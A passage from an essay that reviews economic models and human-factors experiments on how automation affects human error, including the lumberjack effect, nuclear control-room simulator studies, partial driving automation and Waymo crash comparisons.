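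The link between entropy and decision time is less well supported than the scaling law. It rests on experiments by Hick and by Hyman in the early 1950s, which found that reaction time rises linearly with the entropy of a choice, and on later studies of reading and simple decisions. People in those studies chose from scratch, whereas someone given a short list by a machine may look at the whole picture again before trusting the list. In that case, the machine saves less time than the formula implies.

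### When the firm stops

Each unit of loss that the AI removes saves the same amount of labour, but each unit costs more to remove than the last. If the saving is still larger than the cost when the AI reaches the workers' normal accuracy, the firm should automate the visual work fully. If the cost exceeds the saving before then, the firm should stop at that point and have people do the rest.

The firm then has to check that the whole project pays for itself, including a fixed cost of about $3.5 million over five years for the engineers who build and maintain the system. Suppose a task takes up 5 percent of the time of workers who cost $100,000 a year each. The firm would need more than 150 such workers to recover the fixed cost, even before paying for data or computing. This result depends heavily on the $3.5 million figure, which comes from a single IBM project on forecasting, not vision.

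Li and colleagues asked 3,778 people who knew the occupations how often workers get each task wrong, and how often they would if they had to guess, for example while blindfolded. GPT-4o estimated how many separate judgements each task involves and how many possible answers each judgement has, and five researchers checked its estimates. The number of judgements matters because errors add up. A driver inspecting a truck may make 20 separate checks, so if drivers get 4 percent of inspections wrong, an AI system can get each check wrong only 0.2 percent of the time to match them.

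The resulting estimates cover 420 visual tasks in the United States, and they are shares of the pay for visual work. If every firm builds its own system, full automation replaces 2.4 percent of that pay and partial automation replaces 8.4 percent. People keep the other 89.2 percent. More than 99.99 percent of firms automate nothing, because most firms are small. If one system serves the whole economy, the fixed cost is spread so thinly that full automation replaces 95.8 percent of the pay, partial automation 3.8 percent, and people keep 0.4 percent. (Even then, this is less than 4 percent of all pay in the economy, since most work isn't visual.)

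Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome, not only a stage on the way to full automation. Their numbers support this only when each firm builds its own system. Firms already pay per use for language models from a few large providers, which is closer to the case where firms share a system.

The table shows four of their tasks, on the assumption that each industry group shares one system.

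| Task | Possible answers | Separate judgements | Share of working time | Share of the task automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baggage screeners: finding suspicious bags from printouts | 3 | 2 | 4.1% | 100%, all of it fully |
| Baggage screeners: X-raying carry-on items | 10 | 2 | 2.8% | over 99%, nearly all of it fully |
| Zoologists: identifying animals | 260 | 1 | 7.1% | 72%, all of it partially |
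| Zoologists: estimating wildlife populations | 251 | 10 | 6.1% | 12%, all of it partially |

Identifying an animal among 260 species starts with about five times as much uncertainty as sorting a bag into one of three kinds, and there are fewer zoologists to share the cost of a good system. The best policy is for the AI to take over about 72 percent of the zoologists' work.

The 72 percent average may not describe any actual workplace. Where partial automation is the best choice at this scale, the AI does 93.4 percent of the visual work on average, and nearly all the systems do more than 90 percent. The 72 percent could therefore come from averaging industries that automate almost everything with others that automate nothing. What Li and colleagues call partial automation usually leaves people with little of the visual work.

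### What the model holds fixed

In Li and colleagues' model, the remaining workers' error rate doesn't depend on the share of work that is automated. Li and colleagues set the required accuracy at the workers' present error rate and assume that people always bring the work up to that standard, however little of it they still do. The cost formula has no term for errors. They also assume that people take the same time per unit of uncertainty whether they do all the work or a twentieth of it. The trade-off is smooth because more accurate AI costs steadily more, so the smoothness isn't evidence about how human error behaves.

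The last part of a task could easily take people longer than it does in the model, because they may have lost their understanding of the task or been left with the hard cases. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which is about automating governance reviews, notes that success on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases cost more than average.

Suppose that people still reach the same standard but need more time to do so as the machine takes over, so that each unit of leftover work takes 1 + γr times as long as before. Their share of the original working time is then (1 − r)(1 + γr), and the saving from automating a little more, which used to be 1 for each dollar of wages, becomes

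1 − γ + 2γr

This is less than 1 when the machine does under half the work and more than 1 when it does over half. A gradual loss of understanding therefore makes firms with a little automation want less and firms with a lot want more.

Most of the partially automated tasks are in the second group. If a system does 93.4 percent of the work and γ is 1, people slow down to just over half their old speed, and the remaining 6.6 percent of the work takes 12.8 percent of the original time. The firm would then pay up to 12.8 percent of the task's wages, instead of 6.6 percent, for an AI system that could finish the job. Some of the partial automation in the estimates would therefore become full automation. A few firms would also give up on AI, because the labour saved drops from 93.4 to 87.2 percent, which may no longer cover the fixed cost.

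A sudden loss of understanding would matter only to firms whose best share of automated work was above the threshold, as the insurer's was. If people slowed down only once the machine did 80 percent of the work, a firm whose best share was 93 percent would have to either cut back to just under 80 percent or consider automating the rest. The same argument would apply if firms accepted more errors instead of paying for more time, with the cost of those errors replacing the extra wages.

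Li and colleagues also leave out the benefit of an AI system that makes fewer mistakes than the firm's workers. Counting that benefit would favour full automation, whatever happens to the workers who remain.

### Automation that arrives in lumps

The fixed cost already makes adoption lumpy in this model. A growing firm automates nothing until it has enough workers to justify a system, and then it builds one that does most of the task. Adoption is also lumpy in Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model, but there the cause is that tasks within a job depend on one another. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, because one badly done task can spoil everything else.

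*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on the economist Alex Imas's blog, describes a model in which a worker has fixed hours, the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and the task qualities are multiplied together. The firm can rent a machine that does one task at a fixed quality.

If a job has two tasks and a machine takes over one, the worker can spend twice as long on the other and do it twice as well. Output rises as long as the machine does its task more than half as well as the worker did.

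With three tasks, the firm may want to automate two of them or none. Suppose the worker's output is worth $100 when all three are manual, and a machine rents for $200 per task. If the machine is 1.3 times as good as the worker was, automating one task raises output to $292.50, which leaves $92.50 after rent, less than the manual output. Automating two raises output to $507, which leaves $107. If the machine is only 1.29 times as good, automating two leaves just over $99, so the firm should stay with manual work. Improving the machine by less than 1 percent therefore moves the firm from automating no tasks to automating two.

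The worker in this example does the remaining task three times as well as before. If higher quality means fewer mistakes, the human error hazard falls just as automation jumps.

The essay adds that firms have a special reason to automate the last task in a job. A firm that spends $10 million to automate one of a worker's twenty tasks still has to pay the worker, but if it spends the same amount on the only remaining task, it saves the whole wage. A job could therefore look safe for years and then disappear quickly, even if the worker was as competent as ever.

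Practice can also make output rise in jumps as a firm automates more tasks. In *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, doing one task makes a worker more productive at related ones. When machines can do the first few tasks in a related group, workers keep doing some of them by hand because it helps with the rest, and output hardly changes. Automating the remaining tasks raises output more. Lost practice partly explains this pattern, which doesn't require a threshold in the worker's skill.

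### Checking once at the end

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by Mert Demirer, John Horton and colleagues, gives a simpler reason for automating neighbouring steps together. In its model, a person has to check the AI's output only at the end of a run of steps. A data scientist, for example, can ask an AI system to fetch data, analyse it and draft a report, and then check only the report. If the report is wrong, the AI tries again until the report is right.

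Demirer and colleagues give an example with three consecutive steps, with times shown here in minutes although they don't specify a unit. The first step takes a person 25 minutes, and the AI gets it right 95 percent of the time. The second takes a person 6 minutes, and the AI succeeds only 30 percent of the time. The third takes a person 8 minutes, or 4 minutes to prompt the AI and check the result, and the AI succeeds 90 percent of the time. If each step is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and the AI the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. Giving all three to the AI takes only 15.6 minutes, even though it needs nearly four attempts on average, because each attempt requires only one 4-minute check. The AI does the second step despite being bad at it because bringing in a person would interrupt the run.

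Small improvements in AI can reorganise the work. In a two-step example, Demirer and colleagues measure AI quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The firm uses no AI below 0.5, gives it one step from 0.5 to about 0.92, and gives it both steps above that. The order of the steps also matters, so two firms with identical staff and AI could automate very different shares of their work. In another example, a firm gives the AI two of its four steps if the two easy ones are next to each other, and none if they alternate with hard ones.

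Over a longer period, firms can also redraw jobs. They then have to count the time workers spend on hand-offs, explaining unfinished work to the next person. Quicker hand-offs favour narrow jobs, while lower skill requirements can make broad jobs cheaper, so Demirer and colleagues don't predict which way jobs will change. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that when technology improves smoothly, the content of jobs also changes smoothly until the number of jobs changes, and then the work reorganises abruptly.

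Some evidence suggests that AI is currently used in chains of consecutive tasks. Demirer and colleagues combined a US database of occupational tasks with records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. Tasks done by AI came in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than expected by chance. Among similar tasks in different occupations, AI was 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one immediately before or after. A language model supplied the order of these tasks, but runs were also longer than chance in a smaller set of business processes whose order practitioners had recorded. In that smaller set, processes whose AI-suitable steps were scattered used less AI, but the occupational data showed no clear effect of scattering. These correlations, all from one point in time, are consistent with firms automating neighbouring steps together, but they don't show that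 any firm's automation share jumped.

### What a jump in automation can reveal

In the chaining model, people never make mistakes when checking, so human error cannot cause the model's jumps in automation. Workers in Li's model have a constant error rate, and those in Gans and Goldfarb's model get better at the tasks they still do. As with the firm that only recalculates its costs, a jump in automation alone is not evidence that staff stopped understanding the work.

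A jump in errors at the same time as a jump in automation isn't enough to show a threshold either. In the earlier insurer example, clerks get gradually worse, from 2 errors per thousand claims with no automation to 6 with almost complete automation. If shared checks or a fixed cost make the insurer go from 0 to 90 percent automation in one step, its clerks' error rate jumps from 2 to 5.6 per thousand. The records would look just like a threshold, although the underlying curve is a straight line.

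Causation can also run from automation to error. When AI performs a chain of steps, no one sees the intermediate ones, and Demirer and colleagues assume that checking a report takes no longer when the AI also did the analysis behind it. They note that a little extra checking time for each hidden step would not change their argument. But if people become much worse at spotting errors when they haven't followed the analysis, a firm that makes a jump in automation purely to save time may also lose their understanding.

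Industry averages can look smooth even when individual firms jump, just as an office average can hide jumps by individual clerks. Company records are also poor evidence of the curve's shape, because a firm that jumps from one level of automation to another never operates at the levels in between. Measuring what happens at those levels, and separating the possible causes statistically, usually requires having people work at levels of automation that no cost-minimising firm would choose.

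## Simulator experiments and the nuclear control room

Firms skip some levels of automation, but researchers can test people at any level in a simulator. They choose how much the machine does, switch the automation off without warning and measure how well people cope. Since about 1990 they have compared levels of automation this way, mostly with students doing simplified versions of jobs such as air traffic control.

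### Ranking systems by degree of automation

Human-factors researchers divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can help at any stage. In a hospital, one system might flag abnormal symptoms, another combine them into a diagnosis, a third recommend a treatment, and an infusion pump deliver it.

The degree of automation can vary within each stage. For choosing an action, a system at a low level lists options, one at a higher level picks an option and carries it out unless somebody vetoes it, and one at the highest level decides without human involvement.

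The *degree of automation* combines the stage and the level. Other things being equal, a system has a higher degree if it does more within a stage or also covers a later stage. Some systems can't be ranked against each other, such as one that makes excellent diagnoses and one that makes poor diagnoses but also suggests treatments. The scale also gives only an order, so a designer can tell that the third of four systems automates more than the second, but not by how much.

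The degree of automation differs from the automation share in the insurance example, where the machine took over whole claims and clerks never saw them. A higher degree usually means the machine does more of the stages in every case, while a person still has some part in each case. Nobody can say whether adding treatment advice to a diagnosis system raises the automation share from 0.5 to 0.6 or to 0.8.

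### The lumberjack trade-off

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the designs in each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by results. They treated two designs as tied if the difference between their results wasn't statistically significant.

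They compared the two orderings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the more automated design in every pair has the higher score and −1 if it always has the lower one. They then averaged tau across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.509 |
| Performance after returning to manual work | 9 | −0.337 |
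| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.242 |

More automation therefore went with better results when the automation worked normally and worse results after it failed. The result for situation awareness barely reached statistical significance, and the result for workload narrowly missed it. Wickens had named this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. NASA training slides use the same comparison and add that the harm is greatest the first time the automation fails.

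Performance after returning to manual work is the closest of these measures to the human error hazard. Performance while the automation is working depends on both the person and the machine, so it can improve even as the person gets worse. But the manual measure covers an unusual moment, when someone has to take back an entire task, whereas the insurer's clerks made their errors during ordinary work on the claims they had kept.

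Despite the trade-off, more automation can still be the better choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a highly automated system leads to 1 error per 1,000 operations when it works and 400 when it is broken, while a simpler system leads to 4 and 100. The highly automated system produces fewer errors overall as long as each system is broken less than about 1 percent of the time. To compare systems this way, a designer needs the sizes of both effects, which rank correlations don't give.

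### What the critical boundary rests on

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for factors that strengthened the trade-off. The participants' expertise, the number of tasks they handled at once and the design of the displays made no clear difference. It did matter whether an experiment compared systems that only analyse information with systems that also choose an action. Onnasch and colleagues called the line between these two kinds of system a "critical boundary". In the six experiments that crossed it, the average correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after returning to manual work.

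Their explanation is that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. An operator who chooses each action has to keep track of the situation, and loses that reason for keeping track when a machine chooses.

However, only two of the six experiments tested people after a complete breakdown, so the figure of −0.90 is based on just those two, with correlations of −1 and −0.816. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them, Onnasch and Manzey, also worked on the meta-analysis. The average for the other seven experiments with a return to manual work is much weaker, at about −0.17. But one of those seven, by Endsley and Kiris in 1995, has a correlation of −0.837, slightly stronger than one of the two that crossed the boundary. The meta-analysis team also identified the boundary's effect after trying several other explanations, and such a search sometimes finds a pattern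 by chance.

A stronger correlation doesn't mean a sharper drop either, because Kendall's tau ignores the size of each change. Suppose four designs, in order of automation, lead to 2, 8, 14 and 20 errors per hundred operations, and all the differences are significant. The correlation between automation and errors is 1. If the numbers are 2, 3, 19 and 20, it is still 1, although nearly all the increase now happens between the second and third designs. If the numbers are 2, 2, 20 and 20, a perfect step, the correlation falls to 0.82 because of the ties.

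The experiment with a correlation of −0.816 is consistent with a single drop between otherwise tied designs. A threshold would produce this pattern, but the experiment may also have been too small to detect real differences between the tied designs.

The steepness of a curve also depends on how far apart the designs are on the horizontal axis, and the scale only ranks them. A true jump would remain under any spacing, but finding one would require testing many similar designs on both sides of the boundary. An experimenter might compare a system that lists every option with one that lists three, one that recommends a single option, and one that carries it out after approval. The meta-analysis gives some evidence that performance gets worse somewhere between automated analysis and automated choice, but it can't distinguish a step from a steep slope.

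Onnasch and colleagues concluded that every increase in automation seems to add some risk, even below the boundary, a pattern closer to a steepening slope than to a flat line with a step. They also sketched the alternative, in which performance after a failure stays level up to a high degree of automation and then falls. The best design in that case is just before the fall, at a point they labelled "a", much as the insurer in the threshold model stops just below 0.6. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever taking over from the machine is a serious concern.

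### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubted that these results apply to professionals. They pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Only one of those four tested a return to manual work. In that experiment, 20 air traffic controllers did somewhat worse with an unreliable aid than without it, but the difference wasn't significant, so the meta-analysis counted it as zero.

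Experiments on students could overstate or understate the effects of automation on professional operators. Students learn the task in an hour or two, so they have little understanding to fall back on when the machine stops. But they also have no long-practised skill to lose, and an experiment that lasts a few hours can't show what happens to a professional who spends years watching a machine. *Novices as models of expert operators*, from a test facility of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that students can stand in for operators when the aim is to find workload problems. This gives some support to student experiments, but it concerns workload rather than knowledge of how a reactor behaves.

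*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test with licensed operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. Eight crews of three worked through realistic procedures using a computerised procedure system. Each crew did this by hand and at three degrees of automation, with a different version of the scenario each time.

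The crew first spent about half an hour testing valves that relieve pressure in the plant. One valve stuck open, and the operators were supposed to close a block valve to stop the flow. A disturbance followed, such as a leak or an electrical fault, in which the same relief system had to work. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically and the relief valves opened again. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to keep the plant from losing coolant and cooling too fast.

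Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant effect on workload, on how quickly the crews responded to the failure or on how well they handled it. But at higher degrees of automation, the operators reported more difficulty staying involved in the procedure and poorer cooperation with the system.

### The dispute over the test

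In the same issue of the journal, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested their prediction, because the procedure system had kept working when the valve failed. They thought it plausible that a more automated aid would help a crew manage a fault in the plant as long as the aid itself kept working. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures.

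Wickens and colleagues also objected to how Jamieson and Skraaning measured situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various process readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Wickens and colleagues added that eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference, and that the operators' own complaints deserved more weight.

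In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. To answer the objection about sample size, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They still found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), and they put the statistical power of the new analysis at 0.94. A large effect in this setting is therefore unlikely, but the power figure assumes a particular effect size, and the analysis could have missed smaller effects.

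The disagreement about the valve is partly about which kind of human error matters. In most of the laboratory experiments, the machine stops and the person has to do its job. In the nuclear experiment, the machine is still there but can't continue the procedure once the valve sticks, and the person has to diagnose the fault in the plant. Both kinds of failure happen outside the laboratory. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), by Skraaning and Jamieson, uses three aviation events to argue that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. For example, a faulty sensor can mislead an automatic system that is otherwise working as designed.

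Fifteen commentaries followed. One critic accepted that the stuck valve was a realistic failure but repeated the other objections, and said it would hardly surprise crews after the first scenario. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that some crews never worked out the solution, and that others found it at very different points. The critic also argued that the lumberjack effect only makes trouble more likely, so a few studies that fail to find it don't refute it. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that its supporters present it as a general rule for designers, and that a general rule should show up in realistic work.

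Both points are reasonable, but a rule that holds only on average is much less useful to someone designing a particular control room. The criticism of the awareness measure also seems right, so the reported rise in awareness is weak evidence that automation helped. The lack of any effect on how crews handled the failure is more informative, since the researchers measured what the crews did.

### Null results and a hidden threshold

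If errors rise steadily with automation, four well-separated degrees of automation should show some increase, but if errors jump at a threshold, all four could lie below it and look the same. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) raised this second possibility in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* when discussing an earlier nuclear experiment on automated procedures. In that experiment, automation made routine work more efficient but had no effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload. They asked whether the point "a" in the lumberjack researchers' sketch could explain the result.

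It could, but so could several other things. The participants in that earlier experiment were mostly engineers who worked alone and didn't have to use the automated system. A threshold above the tested range is also compatible with almost any null result, so claiming one exists requires evidence from designs on both sides of it.

The nature of the work could also explain why crossing the boundary made no difference. Even when operators do everything by hand, they follow the steps of a written procedure, so automating it may remove fewer decisions than automating a job in which people choose their own actions. The crews in the 2020 study also still had to work out for themselves what to do about the stuck valve. If making choices preserves understanding, the important quantity may be the number of real choices people still make, which neither the degree of automation nor the automation share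 measures directly.

Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2009 simulator study that comes close to near-exit. The automation took a plant from a cold start to half its reactor power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers used performance records, video, interviews and an expert observer's judgement to find moments when operators seemed to have lost track of the process. They narrowed these to 17 probable cases and, after experts examined them, concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. The study was exploratory and had no manual condition for comparison, so it shows at most that extensive automation doesn't always cause an obvious collapse in performance.

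In another study, the researchers returned to six realistic scenarios from 1998 that experts had classified as having high or low automation, and tried to reproduce the classification from records of what the automatic systems and the operators had done. Some formulas subtracted the number of manual actions from the number of automatic ones, and others used how long each had lasted. None of the formulas matched the experts' classification, and their results differed so much that almost any classification was possible.

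If one reasonable formula places a scenario near the top of the scale and another places it near the bottom, researchers looking for a threshold in a working plant can't say at what level of automation performance changed. Airlines have had a similar difficulty. Several defined levels of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy, then abandoned it because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in many combinations.

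### Newer experiments

Other nuclear experiments don't settle the disagreement. Tao (2021) tested computerised emergency procedures and found that a high level of automation improved performance and reduced mental workload but lowered situation awareness, which fits the lumberjack pattern and contradicts Jamieson and Skraaning. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, compared several degrees of automation in a simulated steam generator task and found that a "consensual" design and a highly automated one were the best two. This suggests that benefits can continue at high degrees of automation, though a combined score can be good even when one of its components gets worse.

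*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) pooled studies from 2000 to 2025 on adaptive automation, which shifts work between people and machines as conditions change. Adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. The analysis doesn't order systems by degree of automation, so it can't be used to confirm or correct the correlations from 2014.

Two experiments from 2025 compared four levels, but neither isolates the human error hazard. In *Beyond Task Performance* (2025), people controlled a task together with a robot, and their joint errors fell with every increase in automation. People felt most in control and most absorbed in the task at the middle levels, even though the team made fewer errors at higher ones. Joint errors don't show how well people would manage without the robot.

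In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025), participants inflated virtual balloons that could burst. They took less risk when automation was higher, and differences in how much control they felt over the outcome explained the effect. The number of burst balloons didn't change significantly. Automation can therefore change how people act even if they understand the task just as well, so a change in behaviour is less reliable evidence of lost understanding.

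*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent test of the critical boundary. In the experiment, 204 students managed simulated air traffic and had to keep aircraft from coming too close together. For half of the students, the system highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely, and the student decided whether to act. For the other half, the system resolved conflicts itself by moving one aircraft to a new altitude.

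Both systems dealt correctly with 24 of the 30 conflicts and missed the same six. Students with the highlighting system resolved the missed conflicts faster, as the lumberjack effect predicts. The study had 102 students in each group, making it much larger than the nuclear studies.

The two groups also had very different amounts of practice. Students with the highlighting system had to decide about every conflict, while those with the automatic system had to handle only the six it missed. The automatic system's share of the conflicts was therefore 0.8, one of the few cases in these experiments where a degree of automation converts easily into an automation share. The slower responses could come from less practice, less attention or not having to choose, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

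The students also resolved fewer missed conflicts at moments when their workload or fatigue was higher than usual for them, and more when their trust in the automation was higher. An earlier experiment by the same group found that rising trust slowed people down, so the effect of trust is uncertain. If each person has a threshold that moves with fatigue and workload, averaging over a session would blur it, just as averaging over clerks does. Two designs are also too few to tell a gradual fall from a sudden one.

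## Cars and airliners: keeping, reducing or removing the human

In the simulator experiments, the more the machine had been doing before a breakdown, the worse people usually coped with it. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, conclude from forty years of research on such problems that a person should stay in control of a complex task until a machine can do all of it, and that the machine should then take over completely. They call this the "cliff-edge" principle. Cars and airliners are a good test of it because both have been partly automated for years.

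### The case for skipping the middle

The cliff in the name refers to a drop in how much people do rather than a jump in their error rate. Young and Stanton describe six levels of automation, from none to full. Manufacturers usually move up a level whenever the technology allows, so the human role shrinks in steps. Young and Stanton propose keeping that role unchanged through all the early levels and then removing it entirely. Their argument depends on the middle levels being bad, but that doesn't require a threshold in human error. In the insurance example, the firm also chose all or nothing when the clerks' errors rose steeply in a straight line.

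The idea goes back to the cognitive scientist Don Norman, who wrote in 1990, as Young and Stanton recount, that automation causes trouble when it can handle many situations but not all, and that designers should either improve it or remove it. In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, Norman (2016) argues that the danger is greatest when the machine does most of the job. A driver needs at least ten seconds to notice a problem and work out what is happening, and at 60 miles an hour the car covers nearly 300 metres in that time.

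Norman's argument is mostly about the driver, but the danger depends just as much on how often the software fails. The argument holds only if drivers get worse faster than the software gets better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's software fails 10 times in a million miles and the driver catches 95 percent of the failures, so that 0.5 get through. If engineers cut the failures to 2, but drivers who now have little to do catch only 60 percent, 0.8 get through and the car is more dangerous than before. If engineers cut the failures to 1, only 0.4 get through, and the car is safer than it was at the start even though the driver still misses 40 percent of the failures.

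Young and Stanton make an exception for sub-tasks that need little or no conscious thought, or that need a response beyond human ability. Stability control can stop a skid without the driver doing anything, and some fast jets are impossible to fly without a computer. Crash records support the exception. Automatic emergency braking, which does nothing until a collision is close, cuts rear-end crashes by about half. *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), from the insurer-funded US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that the benefits of such features add up when a car has several. Drivers with these features still do nearly all the driving, so they lose little practice.

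For tasks that do need conscious control, Young and Stanton would use the same technology to inform people instead of replacing them. For example, the sensors behind adaptive cruise control could warn drivers that they are closing on the car ahead, while the drivers still do the braking. But drivers who can see hazards better with such aids may drive less carefully.

The principle's main drawback is delay. Young and Stanton want perfect reliability before the switch, which they expect to take several decades for driving. They cite a 2017 RAND study by Kalra and Groves, whose models suggest that automated cars only slightly safer than people could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. Young and Stanton reply that such estimates may not account for the problems people have when they work with automation. That is a fair reply for cars that keep a driver in reserve, but a driverless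 car has no driver whose understanding could decline. If crashes are all that matters, driverless cars should replace drivers as soon as they crash less often, because more people would die while we waited for perfection.

### Attention in partly automated cars

Partial driving automation steers the car and controls its speed, leaving the driver mostly to watch the road and stay ready to intervene. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared this arrangement with manual driving. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators.

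With the automation on, drivers looked away from the road more, a moderate effect of about half a standard deviation (95 percent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73). Vasta and Biondi found no significant difference in this effect between road and simulator studies. Drivers also did slightly more unrelated tasks, such as texting, but that result came mainly from three simulator samples, and the seven samples on real roads showed no clear increase. Mental workload was about the same whether drivers were supervising the automation or driving manually.

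In two of the studies, drivers with experience of partial automation were especially likely to do other things while the car drove itself. Drivers may gradually become more trusting and less vigilant as they use these systems. But people who choose the systems may also differ from people who don't.

The studies are good evidence that drivers pay less attention when a machine is steering. But looking away isn't an error in itself, and comparing only two levels of automation can't show whether the decline is smooth or has a threshold.

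### Crash records with partial automation

Crashes are a more direct measure. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) used police reports from 17 US states to compare cars that had partial automation and emergency features with cars that had only the emergency features. The cars were Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. The table gives the crash rate with partial automation divided by the rate without it, so a number below 1 means that cars with partial automation crashed less. Confidence intervals are in brackets.

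| Cars | Type of crash | Motorways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan | Hitting the car in front | 0.74 (0.55 to 1.00) | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.80) |
| Nissan | Drifting out of the lane | 0.75 (0.56 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) |
| BMW | Drifting out of the lane | 0.89 (0.68 to 1.17) | No significant difference |

Cars with Nissan's system had about a quarter fewer of these crashes on motorways, but something else about the cars or their owners probably explains the gap. The gap was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system and it works only when there is a car in front to follow. Better headlights are one possible explanation, since the difference in lane departures was larger in the dark.

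An earlier study of insurance claims for the same models found that partial automation added no benefit beyond the other driver-assistance features. IIHS (2024) concluded that partial automation is a convenience, like power windows or heated seats.

These results don't support the cliff-edge principle either. Young and Stanton write that anything between human and machine control "only causes problems for system performance". If so, cars with partial automation should crash more, but Cicchino found no sign that they do.

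Cicchino could easily have missed a real harm, though, because the data showed which cars had the system but not when drivers were using it. In one trial that Cicchino describes, Volvo drivers used a similar system for only 8 to 20 percent of their motorway miles on average. If BMW drivers used theirs for 15 percent, and it doubled their crash risk while it was on, their overall crash rate would rise by 15 percent, which is inside the BMW interval.

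In early 2024, two Fords using the company's hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles in separate fatal crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the system. In the Philadelphia crash, it also blamed alcohol and distraction, probably from a phone. A drunk driver can hit a stationary car without any automation, so it is hard to say how much difference BlueCruise made there.

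Drivers' attention may also depend on design details other than the automation share. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver steers a little within the lane, whereas General Motors' and Tesla's stop steering. A survey of owners, reported in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, suggests that the first design is better at keeping drivers attentive.

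### Taxis without a driver

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Its cars now provide the best evidence of what happens when a company removes the driver.

Comparing them with human drivers takes some care, because people report only about half of all crashes to the police, while US regulators required companies to report even trivial scrapes by automated vehicles until 2025. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports on 736 crashes of automated vehicles and kept those that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars between 2021 and 2024, over about 50 million miles. The comparison group was everyone who drove in the same urban areas in those years, about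 222 billion miles in all. Both groups exclude motorway driving, because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use motorways at the time.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent (confidence interval 60 to 75 percent). The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven very little, its cars had slightly more crashes than human drivers. Waymo's cars hardly ever rear-ended another vehicle. Other vehicles rear-ended them somewhat less often than they rear-ended human drivers, but that difference could be due to chance.

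Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95 percent. Waymo's injury rate is based on about 180 crashes, so chance could plausibly move it by around 15 percent in either direction, far too little to explain the difference. The company adjusts the human figures for unreported injury crashes and for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The method comes from the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

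Waymo has an obvious interest in the answer, but Teoh and colleagues used a different method and also found a large reduction. The injury figures probably make driverless cars look slightly safer than they are, because many of them carry nobody. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes Teoh and colleagues studied were empty. Waymo's cars may also have driven on a different mix of streets from the human drivers. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. These differences are unlikely to explain a gap of two thirds. Waymo's cars seem safer than human drivers despite being far from perfect, so a rule that kept drivers in them until the software never failed would probably have caused more crashes.

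### Why the comparisons don't isolate lost understanding

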